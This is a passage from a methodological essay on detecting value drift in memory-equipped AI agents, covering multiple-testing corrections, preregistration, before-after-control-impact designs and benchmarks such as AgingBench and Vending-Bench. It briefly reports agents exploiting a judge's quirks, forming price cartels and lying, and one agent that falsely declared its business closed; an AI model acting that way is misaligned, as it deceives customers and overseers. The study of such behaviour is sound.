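The estimated fall after 60 days is 0.01, but the data are consistent with a fall of up to 0.039. If the score kept falling at that higher rate, it could drop by about 0.24 in a year. This figure assumes a steady rate, and the experimenters can't check from the first 60 days whether the rate will hold. The agent might run out of memory in month four and start replacing old notes with summaries, or a dispute with a large customer might change how it handles complaints.

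Zhang and Yang had a model revise 40 research proposals over six rounds with feedback from a judge, to see whether it would learn to exploit that judge's quirks. The data ruled out judge-specific gains of about 0.26 standard deviations or more, but not gains of 0.10 to 0.25. They warn that this bound doesn't limit how much small gains might build up when a pipeline runs for many generations. If each generation added 0.10 standard deviations, ten generations would add one standard deviation.

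The same can happen if the supplier repeats its study every 60 days and always compares the agent with its previous state. Six results of "equivalent within 0.05" are compatible with a total fall of almost 0.30. The experimenters should keep the day-0 notes and compare every later state with them, so that the margin of 0.05 applies to the total change since day 0.

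## Tracking many values at once, and fixing the analysis in advance

The supplier's score adds honest and cautious choices together, but an owner may want to follow many values separately. Suppose the experimenters track 20 scores, such as candor about delays, care with refunds and protection of customers' data. Each has its own 40 conflicts and is as noisy as the original score. If no value has changed and they test each score at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

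$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64,$$

assuming the scores are independent. Two models and two scoring rules would turn 20 tests into 80 and raise the chance to as much as 98%. With an uncorrected test at each of the twelve later checks, a false alarm is nearly certain.

### Which error to limit

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in a family of tests. The false discovery rate is the average share of false alarms among the changes a study reports, counted as zero when it reports none. Benjamini and Hochberg introduced the false discovery rate in 1995 (*Hypothesis testing with e-values*, 2024). If the supplier would suspend its agent after any alarm, it should limit the family-wise error rate. If it only wants a list of scores to examine more closely, it can accept a few false entries and limit the false discovery rate.

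Researchers also have to decide which tests form a family. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, corrected for multiple comparisons separately within four families of hypotheses fixed beforehand. Each family then has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance across the whole study can be as high as 20%.

### Corrections for a fixed set of tests

Bonferroni's method divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 scores has to reach $p \le 0.0025$. Holm's method gives the same family-wise guarantee but can find more significant results. It compares the smallest $p$-value with $0.05/20$, the next with $0.05/19$ and so on, and stops at the first $p$-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest $p$-value is at most $0.05k/20$, and reports the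 scores with the $k$ smallest $p$-values as significant.

Suppose six of the supplier's 20 scores have $p$-values below 0.05:

| $p$-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.0026 | 0.0025 | 0.00263 | 0.0050 |
| 0.0078 | 0.0025 | 0.00278 | 0.0075 |
| 0.0095 | 0.0025 | 0.00294 | 0.0100 |
| 0.0130 | 0.0025 | 0.00313 | 0.0125 |
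| 0.0300 | 0.0025 | 0.00333 | 0.0150 |
| **Changes reported** | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Benjamini-Hochberg reports the third score even though 0.0078 exceeds its own threshold, because the fourth score passes.

Bonferroni and Holm work however the scores are related. Benjamini-Hochberg requires independent tests or a particular kind of positive dependence, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). Value scores may violate this requirement, since an agent that becomes more eager to please customers may become less careful with refunds. A correction by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence, but for 20 tests it divides every threshold by about 3.6, so only the first score would pass.

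Correcting for many scores takes more runs. With 21 runs per arm, the Bonferroni correction lowers the chance of detecting a fall of 0.05 in a given score from 82% to 44%. In the formula for the number of runs, 1.96 becomes 3.02, so 80% power requires 39 runs per arm instead of 21.

A max-statistic permutation test recovers some of this loss when scores are correlated:

1. Compute the difference between the arms on each score, divided by its standard error.
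2. Shuffle the arm labels among the runs, keeping each run's 20 scores together, and record the largest absolute difference.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and report only the scores whose real difference exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

Correlated scores tend to be extreme in the same shuffles, which lowers the typical maximum and modestly reduces the number of runs needed. The study needs about 36 runs per arm if every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, and about 32 if the correlation is 0.8.

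The max-statistic test is more useful in small studies. With five runs per arm, a separate two-sided permutation test for each score can't give a $p$-value below $2/252$, or about 0.008, so no score could pass the Bonferroni threshold of $0.05/20 = 0.0025$, however large the change. The max-statistic test can use a threshold of 0.05 because taking the maximum over all 20 scores already corrects for the multiple comparisons.

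### Monitoring many scores continuously

For continuous monitoring, the experimenters can run a separate e-process, or betting test, for each score. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg method to such tests. With $K$ scores, the experimenters rank the gamblers' wealth from largest to smallest and find the largest $k$ for which

$$E_{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{k\alpha},$$

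where $E_{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest wealth and $\alpha$ is 0.05. They report those $k$ scores. This limits the false discovery rate under any dependence between the scores.

For the supplier, if only one score changes, its wealth has to reach 400 instead of 20. With the earlier multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, that takes about 298 differing pairs instead of 149. If four scores change together, each one's wealth only has to reach 100, which takes about 229 pairs.

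If the supplier applies this rule at every check, its bets on each score have to be fair given every earlier answer on all 20 scores. Suppose the bets on candor are fair given only the earlier candor answers, and a fault in the model service shows up first in the refund answers and then in the candor answers. Someone who watches both scores can use the refund answers to choose when to stop, and the guarantee for candor may fail. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out this problem in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*.

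*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) proposes running one e-detector per score and applying a correction at each check to find out which score changed and when. When monitoring has no end date, strict control of false discoveries can push the alarm threshold up over time, so a change in month ten takes longer to detect than one in month one, according to the review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026). Both works discuss an alternative criterion, "error over patience", which weighs false detections against how long the monitor has been running.

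### One primary outcome, a global test or an index

The experimenters can avoid most of the correction by choosing one primary outcome, such as candor about delays, testing it at the full 5% level, and treating the other scores as secondary. This design takes only 21 runs per arm, but it can miss an agent that stays candid and becomes careless with refunds.

A global test checks whether any of the scores changed. One version adds up the squares of the 20 standardized differences, which makes it good at detecting many small changes in any direction. A global test doesn't identify which scores changed, so the experimenters still need separate tests with their own correction. If one score has changed so much that the global test is sure to detect it, uncorrected tests of the other 19 have a 62% chance of at least one false alarm.

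A composite index averages the scores. It is the most sensitive choice if all the scores move in the same direction, but opposite shifts cancel out. If the supplier's agent becomes less honest by 0.10 and more cautious by 0.10, an index that weights the two equally doesn't change. The table gives the chance of detection with 21 runs per arm and independent scores.

| Method | One score falls by 0.05 | All 20 fall by 0.02 | Ten fall and ten rise by 0.02 |
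|---|---|---|---|
| One primary outcome | 82% if it is the one that fell | 21% | 21% |
| Separate tests with Bonferroni, at least one true change found | 44% | 46% | 46% |
| Sum of squares | 32% | 90% | 90% |
| Average of all scores | 10% | over 99% | 5% |

The 5% in the last row is just the false-alarm rate.

Averaging over models can hide opposite shifts in the same way. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studied how models decide which inherited note to verify. The memory could describe the note to check, give its ID or do both. In one group of two models, adding the ID to the description lowered the share of correct checks by an average of 37.5 percentage points. But correct checks rose from 32 to 40 out of 40 in Mistral Medium 3.5 and fell from 40 to 2 in Claude Opus 5.

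A composite is a reasonable primary outcome if the experimenters fix its weights beforehand and report every component. For the supplier, it may be better to make candor the primary outcome and apply Holm's method to the other 19 scores.

A claim that all 20 values stayed within their equivalence margins needs no correction for multiple tests, because every test has to pass. But this requirement also makes stability hard to show. With 21 runs per arm, each test passes only 78% of the time even if nothing has changed, so 20 independent tests all pass less than 1% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 45 runs per arm.

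### What to register before a drift study

These corrections don't cover analyses that the experimenters tried but didn't report. Preregistration addresses this by having researchers deposit a dated plan before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that such experiments need it because they involve many defensible choices and each attempt costs very little. She tested whether language models' estimates are pulled toward a number mentioned beforehand, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data-handling rule. The results ranged from a strong pull toward the number to a strong push away from it, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion.

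The following plan for the supplier's two-arm study draws on Vaccaro's recommendations and adds items specific to drift.

| Item | What the experimenters could register |
|---|---|
| Model version | The dated model name, access dates, settings and exact instructions, and what happens if the provider withdraws the model |
| Arms | One keeps all notes, the other loses its notes about cancelled orders every night, and both have a day-0 reference |
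| Run count | 21 per arm, with the assumed variance and the seeds |
| Checks | Every 5 days, with 40 conflicts per score and 5 samples per conflict, in interleaved order |
| Exclusions | An answer that picks neither option gets one retry and then counts as missing |
| Crashed runs | They stay in the analysis with their last score, and nobody replaces them |
| Judge | The fixed scoring rule or, for free text, one judge version and prompt applied to all answers at the end |
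| Margin | 0.05, with the reason for it |
| Stopping rule | All runs continue to day 60 unless an agent puts real customers at risk |
| Primary outcome | The difference between the arms in the change in candor from day 0 to day 60 |

The rule for crashed runs matters because crashes may be related to drift. Suppose 18 of the 21 runs in one arm finish with an average fall of 0.03, and the other three crash after their scores fall by 0.20. Including the crashed runs raises the average fall to 0.054, which exceeds the margin. The last score before a crash is only a substitute for the missing day-60 score, so the experimenters should also report the results using the best and worst plausible values for the missing scores.

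Researchers should register the analysis code as well and run it on simulated data first. Tallam's script checked a weaker rule than the one he had recorded, and a test on simulated data could have shown this before the real run.

Registration has a particular weakness in AI experiments, because a researcher can try 50 prompts on an existing model in an afternoon, register the one that worked and then "confirm" it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the procedure now and running it on the first eligible model released afterward. They tried 11 configurations on two tasks in which the true effect was zero. On the two tasks, 73.9% and 72.7% of the configurations that produced a false effect on one model did not do so on the next.

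These rates are weaker evidence for the special value of testing on a new model than they seem. In the second task, which asked models to compare daily calorie intake, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration crossed the threshold for a false effect, so a combination picked at random would have failed to cross it 76% of the time. A configuration that had crossed the threshold on one model was therefore hardly more likely than a random one to cross it on the next, but testing it on fresh data might have exposed the false effect just as well.

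The next model is also the wrong one to test if the supplier wants to know about the model it uses now. Registering the analysis before a live deployment gives similar protection, because nobody can try out analyses on customer letters that don't exist yet. Replaying old letters doesn't give this protection.

### Does registration leave room for exploration?

Vaccaro says that researchers who register an analysis plan can still explore their data, as long as they label the exploration. This matters because they may discover the most important kind of drift by accident, for example by noticing that an agent has started to flatter its oldest customers. A rule limiting them to planned analyses would waste such discoveries.

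The experimenters can use a few early runs as a pilot to revise the conflicts, then leave those runs out of the main analysis. They can also register conditional rules, such as replacing the easiest conflicts if the pilot score exceeds 0.95. Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried, because the final version may be the one that happened to give the expected result.

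Experimenters can explore half of the runs and test what they find on the other half. They have to split the data by run rather than by answer, because answers from the same run share a history. Suppose there are 42 runs per arm, and one of 20 scores has fallen by 0.05. If the experimenters pick the score with the largest fall in the first half and test it in the second, they will find and confirm the right one about two-thirds of the time. Testing all 20 scores on all the runs with a Bonferroni correction would detect the fall about 85% of the time. Splitting therefore loses power for scores they can list beforehand, and is most useful for patterns nobody expected.

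After noticing the flattery, the experimenters can report it as an exploratory finding, write a test for it and register a follow-up study. This takes longer than splitting the runs, but it lets them design the test around what they found.

**Multiverse analysis.** If several analyses are defensible, the experimenters can register all of them and report every result. Three judges, two exclusion rules and two measures of change give 12 analyses. If all 12 show a fall, the finding doesn't depend on those choices. But all 12 use the same runs, so their agreement doesn't protect against chance divergence. The experimenters should also register how they will combine the results, so that they can't emphasize whichever ones suit them.

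Vaccaro argues that low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can easily keep trying versions until one works. She is replying to an objection, which she attributes to Horton and colleagues, that registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Registration is also needed when the code is published, despite the objection that anyone can then rerun the experiment cheaply. Rerunning the published version shows whether it gives the same result again, but not how many other versions the researcher tried.

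### The inherited-memory studies

Nakayashiki's studies show how much a detailed registration can fix in advance and what it can still miss. A model receives six one-line notes from earlier sessions and is allowed to check the original record behind only one of them before acting. The outcome is whether the model picks the target record, which a program scores without a judge. The studies measure responses to changes in a memory, not drift over time, but a drift study could register its plans in the same way.

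The first version of the paper covers twelve registered studies with 14,760 attempts. Before the first real call in each study, Nakayashiki deposited the hypotheses, prompts, list of models, scoring rules, order of runs and analysis script in a public registry. Four of the studies also had a rule for reaching a verdict. One rule required the entire 95% interval for the advantage of a description over a bare ID to be above zero. Six models met it, with an advantage of 35.0 points (31.2 to 38.8). A study of nine other models narrowly missed it, with an advantage of 7.2 points (0.0 to 14.4).

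Nakayashiki did not fix the research program as a whole in advance. He designed each of the first six studies after seeing the previous result. He then planned six follow-ups together, but registered and ran them one at a time. He also settled the paper's order of presentation after the first follow-up finished. Each registration therefore limits the choices within one study, but not the choice of which study to do next.

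Three problems arose within the registered studies:

- **A wrong script.** The first study tested whether a single letter naming the active plan changes which record a model checks. For balance, A meant one plan in half of the runs and the other plan in the rest. The registered script compared the letters instead of the plans, so the effect mostly cancelled, leaving 7.3 points and a verdict that the letter was insufficient. The corrected analysis gave 78.0 points and the opposite verdict. Two reviews had checked that the prompts were balanced, but neither had checked whether the script accounted for it. A newly registered repeat gave 81.7 points.
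- **An unregistered rule for missing data.** In the study of nine models, 14 of 540 attempts failed. The written plan didn't say how to pair the remaining ones, so the script decided. One way of filling in the missing answers would have reversed the verdict.
- **A contaminated run.** In another study, a setting meant to disable web search switched it on for some models. Unexpected charges revealed the fault, and Nakayashiki discarded all 2,100 attempts and repeated the run. He now checks that every prompt has exactly the expected number of tokens. The supplier could do the same for its day-0 reference, whose prompts never change.

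The studies report many 95% intervals without correcting for multiple comparisons. Adding an ID lowered Claude Opus 5's correct checks from 40 to 3 out of 40, a drop large enough to survive any reasonable correction. Correction matters more for smaller effects. One rewording lowered Claude Fable 5's correct checks from 37 to 30 out of 40, but the interval for that change, −33.5 to −1.1 points, barely excludes zero, and the study made 45 such comparisons.

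Four later studies bring the total to 179,352 attempts. The last two used a small Llama model with an add-on meant to make it resist planted instructions. They tested whether strengthening the add-on reduced the benefit of giving an ID along with the description. The registered rule required the whole interval for the change to lie below −10 points. The first test, with 36 groups of scenarios, estimated −17.5 points (−26.7 to −8.1) and failed. Nakayashiki then registered a second test with 337 groups, which estimated −16.6 points (−19.4 to −13.8) and passed.

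He chose the larger sample after the failure, so the rule had more than one chance to pass across the two studies, and the second study's 5% level doesn't account for that. The extra chance is very unlikely to explain this result, because the second estimate is more than four standard errors beyond −10. A narrow pass on a second or third attempt would be much weaker evidence.

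## Before-and-after comparisons and cohorts of agents

In the supplier's two-arm study, the experimenters decide which agents lose their notes about cancelled orders. Experimenters often can't assign agents this way. A company may already have switched on memory for some of its agents, or a provider may update the model behind all of them. Ecologists developed the before-after-control-impact design for the same difficulty, which they face when a power plant starts up on one stretch of coast. They sample an affected site and an unaffected one before and after the plant starts, then check whether the difference between the sites has changed.

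### The dispute over a single control site

In 1979, the ecologist Roger Green recommended sampling each site once before a disturbance and once after it. Stewart-Oaten, Murdoch and Parker (1986), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, explain why this fails. The number of animals at a site on a given day depends partly on chance events such as storms, births and movements. A power plant may change the mean, which is the average number one would find if the same period could happen many times over. Green estimated error from the spread among samples taken on the same day, which reflects how well the samples measure that day's number but not how far that number is from the mean. Researchers make the same mistake when they count 1,000 answers from one agent run as independent.

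Their remedy is to sample both sites at the same time on many dates before and after the plant starts. Each date contributes only one number, the difference between the sites, and a t test compares the earlier differences with the later ones. Seasons and large storms affect both sites, so they mostly cancel out.

Underwood (1996), in *Environmental Design and Analysis in Marine Environmental Sampling*, agrees that repeated sampling is necessary but says the results still can't be interpreted with a single control, because populations at two undisturbed sites can drift apart or converge without any human cause. He recommends several control sites, chosen at random from similar places and sampled repeatedly before and after the event. To show an effect, the affected site then has to change by more than the control sites typically change relative to each other. If the controls vary a lot, this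 test has little power unless there are many of them.

Stewart-Oaten and colleagues had argued that a single control can be enough, because the question concerns one plant in one place and most chance influences in the open sea are small, brief or felt at both sites. They conceded that a chance influence that is large, local and long-lasting would undermine the test. This favors Underwood's position for agents with memory, because a chance sentence in one agent's notes on day 3 can still affect that agent, and no other, on day 60.

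Experimenters can also copy an agent just before the event and run several copies with the event and several without it. This gives them the repeated histories that ecologists studying a coast can only imagine. But it requires simulated or replayed customers. A real customer can deal with only one version of the agent, so the supplier, like the ecologists, cannot repeat the same history with and without the event.

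### The estimate for the supplier

For an agent, the impact could be a new memory, a model update or a new class of user. New users can affect more than their own conversations. Zhang and colleagues found that memory deteriorated faster when a single update combined lessons from different kinds of tasks, so an agent's notes about new customers might also distort its notes about old ones.

Suppose the supplier has 42 agents, one per branch. After day 60, the 21 branches in industrial areas start serving resellers, who bargain hard. The experimenters test copies of all the agents on days 60 and 120.

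| Agents | Day 60 | Day 120 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to resellers | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| Not exposed | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.02 |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, which economists call a difference-in-differences:

$$(0.74 - 0.80) - (0.78 - 0.80) = -0.04.$$

Someone using a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole fall of 0.06 to the resellers. With the same variances as in the two-arm study, the standard error is 0.0175 and the 95% interval runs from −0.074 to −0.006.

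With one exposed agent and one control, the standard error would be 0.08. Following Underwood's advice and using 20 controls would lower it only to 0.058, because the exposed agent's chance divergence remains. Detecting an effect of this size requires exposing many agents, which a software company can usually do, unlike a power company that builds one plant.

The scale of measurement matters if the groups start at different levels. Near the San Onofre nuclear power station in California, Stewart-Oaten and colleagues found that the difference in a small arthropod's numbers between two sites was larger when the animals were abundant. Taking logarithms of the counts largely removed this pattern. For value scores, the corresponding scale is the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the probability of an honest or cautious choice divided by the probability of the other choice. Suppose the exposed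 agents start at 0.80 and the others at 0.95, and a model update multiplies everyone's odds by 0.8. The scores fall to 0.762 and 0.938, so comparing the changes in raw scores gives an effect of −0.026 even though the resellers changed nothing. On the log-odds scale, the estimate is zero. In the table, both groups start at 0.80, which largely avoids the problem.

An event can also make an agent less consistent without changing its average score. *Beyond BACI* (1991) presents sampling designs for detecting disturbances that change how much a population fluctuates over time. If an exposed agent scores 0.70 in some weeks and 0.90 in others, its average may still be 0.80, but customers in the low-scoring weeks get a much less honest agent. The experimenters can check for this by comparing how much the scores vary between checks, beyond sampling noise, before and after the event.

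### Parallel trends

The estimate of −0.04 depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that without the resellers, both groups would have changed by the same average amount. If $Y^0$ is the score an agent would have had without the event, the assumption is

$$E[Y^0_{120} - Y^0_{60} \mid \text{exposed}] = E[Y^0_{120} - Y^0_{60} \mid \text{not exposed}].$$

Nobody can observe $Y^0_{120}$ for the exposed agents, so the assumption can't be tested directly. The experimenters can only check whether the two groups were changing at the same rate before day 60.

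Such a test can often miss a difference in trends large enough to matter. If the industrial branches' agents were already losing 0.02 more than the others every 60 days, that would account for half of the estimated effect. A test based on the 13 checks up to day 60 would detect a difference of that size less than 30% of the time. The experimenters should therefore report the confidence interval for the earlier difference in trends, which would extend about 0.028 to each side of the estimate, instead of concluding that the trends were parallel because the test detected no difference.

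If the earlier trends clearly differ, one can extend them past day 60 and measure how far the later measurements depart from them, but this assumes the trends would have continued unchanged. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues advise against this method in most cases. For a marine worm near San Onofre, the difference between the sites seemed to be shrinking before the plant started. The researchers would leave such a species out of the analysis instead of correcting for the trend.

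How a company chooses which agents to expose can also create a false effect. Suppose all 42 agents have an unchanging true score of 0.80, and the supplier sends the resellers to the 21 agents that scored best on day 60. Luck alone gives those agents a day-60 average of about 0.82 and the others about 0.78. At the next test both groups average 0.80, so the calculation gives an effect of about −0.04. The experimenters can prevent this by testing all the agents again after the choice and using the new scores as the baseline.

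Even if trends were perfectly parallel before the event, a second cause could begin at the same time as the event. If a strike delays deliveries in the industrial areas from day 65, the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the resellers. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues acknowledge that such a coincidence would be hard to detect in the data, and recommend studying the mechanism. Here the experimenters could remove the notes about resellers from copies of the exposed agents and see whether the scores recover.

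### Spillover between agents

A control has to be out of reach of the event but subject to everything else that affects the exposed group. These requirements conflict. Underwood gives the example of dredging for an airport runway, where engineers hope to contain the silt but nobody knows beforehand how far it will spread. The dredging may affect a seagrass bed nearby, while one far away may have different weather and currents.

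Agents can affect each other through shared notes, forwarded emails or customers who deal with two branches. If the unexposed agents' scores fell by 0.02 only because those agents read the exposed agents' notes about resellers, the resellers' true effect on the exposed agents is −0.06, and the estimate of −0.04 understates it. Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. If the most difficult customers move to the industrial branches, the unexposed agents get easier work, and their better scores make the exposed agents look worse.

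The supplier can use two control groups, one that exchanges messages with the exposed agents and one that doesn't. If the isolated controls stay at 0.80 while the connected controls fall to 0.78, spillover is a likely explanation. If both fall to 0.78, a cause common to all branches is more plausible. Agents that share a memory have to be all exposed or all unexposed.

### Staggered starts and events without a control

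Companies often introduce a feature gradually. If the supplier switches on memory in one third of its branches on day 20, another third on day 40 and the rest on day 60, a single coincidence can't easily explain a fall that follows each date. The supplier may also be willing to randomize the order of the branches, even if it insists that every branch eventually gets the feature.

Using agents that already have memory as controls for agents that have just received it can hide drift. Suppose memory lowers a score by 0.01 every 20 days. Between days 60 and 80, the last group to receive memory falls by 0.01, but so does the first group, which has had memory since day 20. The difference between their changes is zero, although memory is lowering both groups' scores. Each group should be compared only with agents that don't have memory yet. Once every branch has memory, no valid control is left,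 so it is worth keeping a few branches without it for longer.

The effect of memory may well change over time. *LiveMACE* (2026) compared trading agents with and without memory, over a full trial and a later phase that began after at least ten days of accumulating notes. For Gemini, memory lowered returns by 1.32 percentage points over the full trial but raised them by 0.53 points in the later phase. The study measured returns rather than values, and some of the changes may be market noise. Memory lowered GPT's returns by 1.46 points over the full trial and by 1.80 points in the later phase, but its memory contained a single entry throughout, so accumulating notes can't explain that change. The changes for DeepSeek and Grok were smaller than GPT's.

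A model update can reach every agent on the same day, which leaves no unexposed group at all. An interrupted time series uses the earlier trend as a substitute:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - T) D_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where the update takes place on day $T$ and $D_t$ is 0 before it and 1 afterward. $\beta_2$ is the sudden jump and $\beta_3$ the change in the daily trend. For one agent tested every five days for 60 days on each side, the estimated jump has a standard error of about 0.023, so a jump below 0.06 would often go undetected. Averaging over 42 agents makes the estimate far more precise, but it doesn't help if anything else happened that week. Underwood rejects this kind of evidence for environmental impacts for that reason. A saved day-0 copy, tested just before and just after the update, would show whether the update also affects an agent that has no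 history.

Long series from a few agents raise another problem, because neighboring scores from the same agent tend to be alike. If consecutive differences between an exposed agent and its control have a correlation of $\rho$, Stewart-Oaten and colleagues calculate that the t statistic is too large by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ the factor is 1.73, so a test statistic of 2.4, which looks significant, falls to about 1.4 after correction. More test dates at the same spacing don't reduce this factor. With many agents, the simplest solution is to compute one change per agent and compare those changes.

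Underwood advises choosing test dates at random. If the supplier's agent works Monday to Friday, a test after every fifth session always falls on the same weekday, which may be the day complaints arrive. The experimenters could instead draw one day at random from each five-day block and test exposed and unexposed agents on the same day.

### Age, period and cohort

Many companies start new agents every few weeks and keep the old ones running. A cohort is a group of agents that started at the same time, and following several cohorts seems a natural way to see whether agents drift as they get older. Suppose the supplier's records look like this:

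| Started in | January | March | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| March | | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| May | | | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Two explanations fit this table. The obvious one is that agents lose 0.02 for every two months of work. The other is that age has no effect, but the model service gets worse by 0.02 every two months and each new cohort starts with house rules worth 0.02 more than the previous cohort's. All the agents would then get worse over time, while the improved rules would bring each new cohort back to 0.80.

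More data of this kind can't settle the question, because an agent's age $a$ is always the calendar date $p$ minus its starting date $c$. Suppose the score depends on all three through $\alpha a + \pi p + \gamma c$. For any number $k$,

$$(\alpha + k)a + (\pi - k)p + (\gamma + k)c = \alpha a + \pi p + \gamma c,$$

since $a - p + c = 0$. Infinitely many combinations of the three trends therefore fit equally well, and choosing between them takes an assumption, for instance that the starting cohorts don't differ. Only straight-line trends are interchangeable in this way. If every cohort's score drops suddenly at the age of 30 days, whatever the date, age is the likely cause.

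Researchers who study people can't avoid this problem, since nobody can be born today with the upbringing of 1950. The supplier, however, can start a saved copy of the January agent in July. The copy has the January rules and an age of zero, so it should score 0.80 if age caused the decline and 0.74 if the service did.

A test on the first day measures only how July affects a fresh agent. Working through July may also change agents differently from working through January, for example because a shortage makes customers angrier. To measure this, the supplier would start copies of the same day-0 agent in January, March and May and let each work for 60 days. Differences between copies at the same age would then come from the months they worked in and from chance, so the supplier would need several copies for each start date.

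### When failing agents are reset

Operators don't usually leave a badly behaved agent running for the sake of a study. Suppose half of the supplier's agents stay at 0.80, the other half lose 0.02 a month, and the supplier resets any agent that reaches 0.70. The average falls to 0.76 by the fourth month. In the fifth, the declining agents reach 0.70 and are reset to their day-0 notes, which brings the average back to 0.80. Resetting every agent that drifted makes it look as if the agents recovered.

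Excluding the reset agents gives the same misleading average, because only the stable half remains. Cohort comparisons are biased too, since an old cohort contains only the agents that nobody had a reason to reset. In a before-and-after comparison, resets among the exposed agents can hide most of the harm.

The experimenters should save each agent's notes just before a reset and include its last score in the analysis, as with crashed runs. They should also report the share of agents reset by each age, which also measures drift if the reset rule stays the same. If the supplier can replay the later customer messages to the saved copy, it can estimate how much further the agent's score would have fallen, though the replayed messages won't change in response to what the copy does.

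### AgingBench

Zhu and colleagues, cited in the first section, introduced AgingBench, a test that follows agents through simulated histories. It covers 400 runs, ten memory systems and six models. It measures reliability rather than values. Agents answer questions about stored facts, such as a library membership number or the user's current coworking space, and their answers are scored by a fixed rule.

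Its design is nevertheless close to what a study of value drift needs. In the main experiments, the agents answer a fixed set of questions at ten points between sessions 8 and 50, and answering doesn't change their memory. Each combination of model and memory system usually has 18 histories with different planted facts, and Zhu and colleagues report how much the results vary between them. The histories reuse some of the surrounding conversations, so they are not fully independent.

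AgingBench also includes a before-after-control-impact experiment with an exact control. At session 30, another model takes over writing the memory, while a paired run of the same history continues with the original model. The loss due to the switch is the share of stored facts that survive to session 50 in the paired run, minus the share that survive after the switch. When the agent kept its own notes, switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-6 Luna raised the share that survived by 21 percentage points, and the opposite switch lowered it by 18 points. Both results are about three standard errors from zero. Switching models made little difference in memory systems that retrieve stored records.

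A newer model is not always better at retention. With a memory that repeatedly rewrites itself, switching from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 lowered the score by 64 points. An operator judging only by the two models' general ability would have expected an improvement.

Because the sessions are simulated, an agent can reach session 50 without weeks passing in which the service might change. This makes age and period easier to separate than in a live deployment. The supplier's experimenters could put their 40 conflicts to the agents at the same ten points. But the conversations in AgingBench, including the assistant's replies, are written in advance, and the agents take notes on them but make no decisions. Such a study could therefore detect drift caused by reading and rewriting notes, but not drift caused by an agent's own decisions.

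## What long-running deployments show about drift

Since 2023, companies and researchers have let agents run shops, raise money and post on social networks for weeks or months, and published what happened. These accounts describe behavior that few experimenters would have thought to test for. But nobody designed these projects to measure value drift, and most lack the comparisons needed to detect it.

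### Simulated lives and simulated shops

An early example is *Generative Agents* (2023), which put 25 characters in a small virtual town. The program recorded all of each character's experiences in ordinary language, had the model condense them into more general reflections, and retrieved these memories to plan what the character did next. The study evaluated whether the behavior was believable. A character that slowly became less honest could still have seemed believable, because people sometimes become less honest too.

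*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether an agent can keep doing a simple job. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash. At each step, the model reads the last 30,000 tokens of its history, and it can store notes in three kinds of database. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The longest run covered 222 simulated days, but most runs took only 5 to 10 hours of real time.

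On average, every model stopped selling before its runs ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which earned the most, stopped after an average of 102 days. Backlund and Petersson tested whether a full context window was the cause by comparing the day sales stopped with the day the window filled up. The correlation across nine models was only 0.167, and they concluded that growing input length alone could not explain the decline.

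This correlation is weak evidence either way. With nine data points, its 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, and removing Gemini 2.0 Pro alone would raise the correlation to 0.81. That model's average and lowest results are identical to the cent, so its data point may come from a single run.

Better evidence comes from Sonnet, which kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context window filled and its input stopped growing. But an agent can still lose important information later, because the oldest messages drop out once the window is full, and Sonnet never looked up the daily summaries it wrote for itself.

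Sonnet's shortest run ended in a breakdown. The agent assumed that an order had arrived, failed to restock the machine and announced that the business had closed. When the daily fee continued, it reported the fee to the FBI as a financial crime. This kind of breakdown occurred in one of five runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. A complete breakdown may not be apparent from the final balance. The agent still had $476 at that point, which equals the lowest final net worth of any Sonnet run and exceeds the average for each of four other models.

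The current version still uses the final balance as its score. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model gets five runs of a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a further version, the Arena, in which several agents, each with one machine, compete. The paper also points out that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

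This is a particular problem for studying values. In a talk summarized by the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, reported that agents had formed price cartels and lied. Both can be profitable, so an agent that became less honest over the year could end up with a better score.

### Real shops, a village and a social network

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent called Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. It kept notes because its full history would not have fit in its context window. Employees ordered through Slack, and Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves. Claudius lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to give discounts and free items.

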